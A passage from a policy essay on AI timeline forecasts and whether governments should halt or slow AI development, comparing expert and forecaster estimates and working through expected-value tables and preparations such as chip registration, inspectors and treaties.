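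The best case for slow progress is that these results, though real, may not reveal much about transformative AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation of remote work is 2045, holds this view. In Epoch AI's comparison, people with long timelines predicted 2025's benchmark results about as well as people with short ones, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't settle who is right about transformative AI.

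There is some support for this view outside the benchmarks. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. Many jobs have no clear score to train on. Growth in computing power and in the number of researchers may also slow, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) themselves expect in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will replace every remote worker by 2028, but weaker reasons to expect a wait of more than 20 years. A wait that long would also require that AI not speed up its own development by much, despite already doing a good deal of the work. METR's findings are some evidence that AI will speed it up considerably.

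### The chance of more than 20 years

The expert panel's answers imply roughly a two-thirds chance that AGI will arrive after the end of 2046, twenty years from the end of 2026, or never. The superforecasters' answers imply about 60%, Erdil's median almost half, and Toby Ord's very wide range perhaps 40%. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, in forecasts from January 2026, gave about a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive before 2160, although their November forecasts presumably imply a lower chance.

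Someone who accepts the panel's view should therefore think a long timeline is more likely than not. The panel's recent record is a reason to give a long timeline a much lower probability. A range of 10–30% seems fair, but this is a judgement, and others could reasonably choose a different range.

The rule shows how much this matters. With a 20% chance of a long timeline, the average gain from halting now if alignment is hard is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 8, or 33.6. On the other original values, the chance that the halt holds must then be at least 41%:

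| Chance of more than 20 years | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.44 |
| 65% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.87 |

The choice here depends little on whether the chance of a long timeline is 10% or 30%, and far more on whether a failed halt does mild or severe harm. Only near-certainty that transformative AI is decades away produces a preference for continuing anywhere near as clear as the 2024 table's, and no forecast from 2026 justifies that certainty.

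### Timelines that policy makes long

The *AI 2040* plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, 14 years from the end of 2026, which is a medium timeline on the 2024 scale. Even if the plan worked perfectly, the timeline would still be too short for cooperative development to be the table's recommendation for hard alignment.

A longer delay, say until 2050, would reach that region in theory, but most of the reasons for continuing development would no longer apply. A halt gives up the benefits of further progress, and governments would already have spent the political capital they could have saved by waiting. Researchers might still make a breakthrough in alignment, but they would have only the models that existed when the halt began. A slowdown is a mixed case because people would still get some of the benefits of better AI.

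The difference between the two kinds of long timeline also affects how governments should read forecasts. Lifland and colleagues' forecast ruled out a deliberate slowdown, but the expert panel's question did not, so its members could allow for regulation that delays AGI. Mowshowitz notes that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit progress.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will take more than 20 years to develop even without policy restraint, and a 15% chance that policy will delay it that long if it would otherwise arrive sooner. The total chance of a long timeline is then 32%, but only the 20% is a reason to keep developing AI. If governments treated the whole 32% as a reason not to act, they would remove the restraint that produced the other 12%.

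### Mistakes in both directions

If governments assume that transformative AI will arrive in 2050 and it arrives in 2028, they will have no treaty, few trained inspectors and no reliable record of where AI chips are. If alignment is hard, they may get no chance to correct the mistake. If they halt development in 2027 and the danger would not have come until 2050, people lose years of growth and medical progress and may be less likely to believe a later warning. But governments can lift the halt once they see their mistake, unless investment in AI has collapsed permanently.

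On the earlier figures, if advanced AI arrives unexpectedly early, the average loss is 20, because alignment has a 50% chance of being hard and the loss in that case is 40. The loss from an unnecessary halt is 5. If a halt would certainly hold, governments should act as if the timeline were short once they think the chance of a short timeline is above 20%. If the unnecessary halt lasted decades and the loss from it were 20, that chance would have to exceed 50%, so a long halt requires much more confidence in short timelines than a brief one.

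A mistaken belief in short timelines can do a different kind of damage if a government responds by racing. A president who hears that superintelligence is two years away may start a national project to build it first, without asking how hard alignment is. Martin and colleagues expect that if the technology is decades away, such a project would speed up AI and worsen international rivalry without securing a lasting advantage. People who publicise short timelines to encourage caution should therefore be just as clear about how hard alignment is.

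Forecasts also change much faster than governments can negotiate, so a treaty that takes three years to conclude can't follow every revision. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster reports moving their forecast from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had run at only about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid development. They raised this to about 75% in July, changed their dates only slightly in August, and then moved them sharply forward in November. Mowshowitz explains that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when something happens.

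### Preparations that work on either timeline

Mowshowitz proposes that a plan should work even if the crucial events come in 2027, and should include a fallback in case they come later. Chip meters that take five to eight years to introduce would arrive too late for 2027, so a plan fails if governments have nothing else to rely on. An emergency pause fails on a longer timeline if nothing is arranged to follow it.

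The most useful preparations make a halt more likely to hold. On the original figures, a halt loses 1.75 on average if it has a 30% chance of holding and gains 3.75 if it has a 50% chance. Within months, governments can begin to register chips, train inspectors, reward whistleblowers and agree on the text of a treaty. They need all of these measures at once if the danger is near. If it is far away, the measures keep a later halt possible while people go on using better AI.

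In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for this kind of preparation. The signatories want people to have "the option to buy time" but don't ask anyone to use it yet, so people with very different timelines can sign. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Given the White House's resistance to a slowdown, that may be the quickest way to begin.

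Better security at AI companies would also help on both timelines. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. On a long timeline, the same protections would keep dangerous methods from spreading before governments were ready to halt development. A capability ceiling like the one in Plan A would also work on either timeline.

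Research money is harder to spend in a way that suits both short and long timelines. Experiments on today's models mainly help if dangerous AI is close, and work on safer alternatives to deep learning mainly helps if it is far off. Funders who are unsure should pay for some of each. Good tests for alignment come closest to being useful in both cases, though testers would have to keep updating them as models changed.

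Preparation alone will not be enough if the shortest forecasts are right. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would give governments some time to prepare while the most dangerous work was on hold. If the pause lasted six months and the forecast behind it was twenty years too early, the pause would have delayed progress by about six months.
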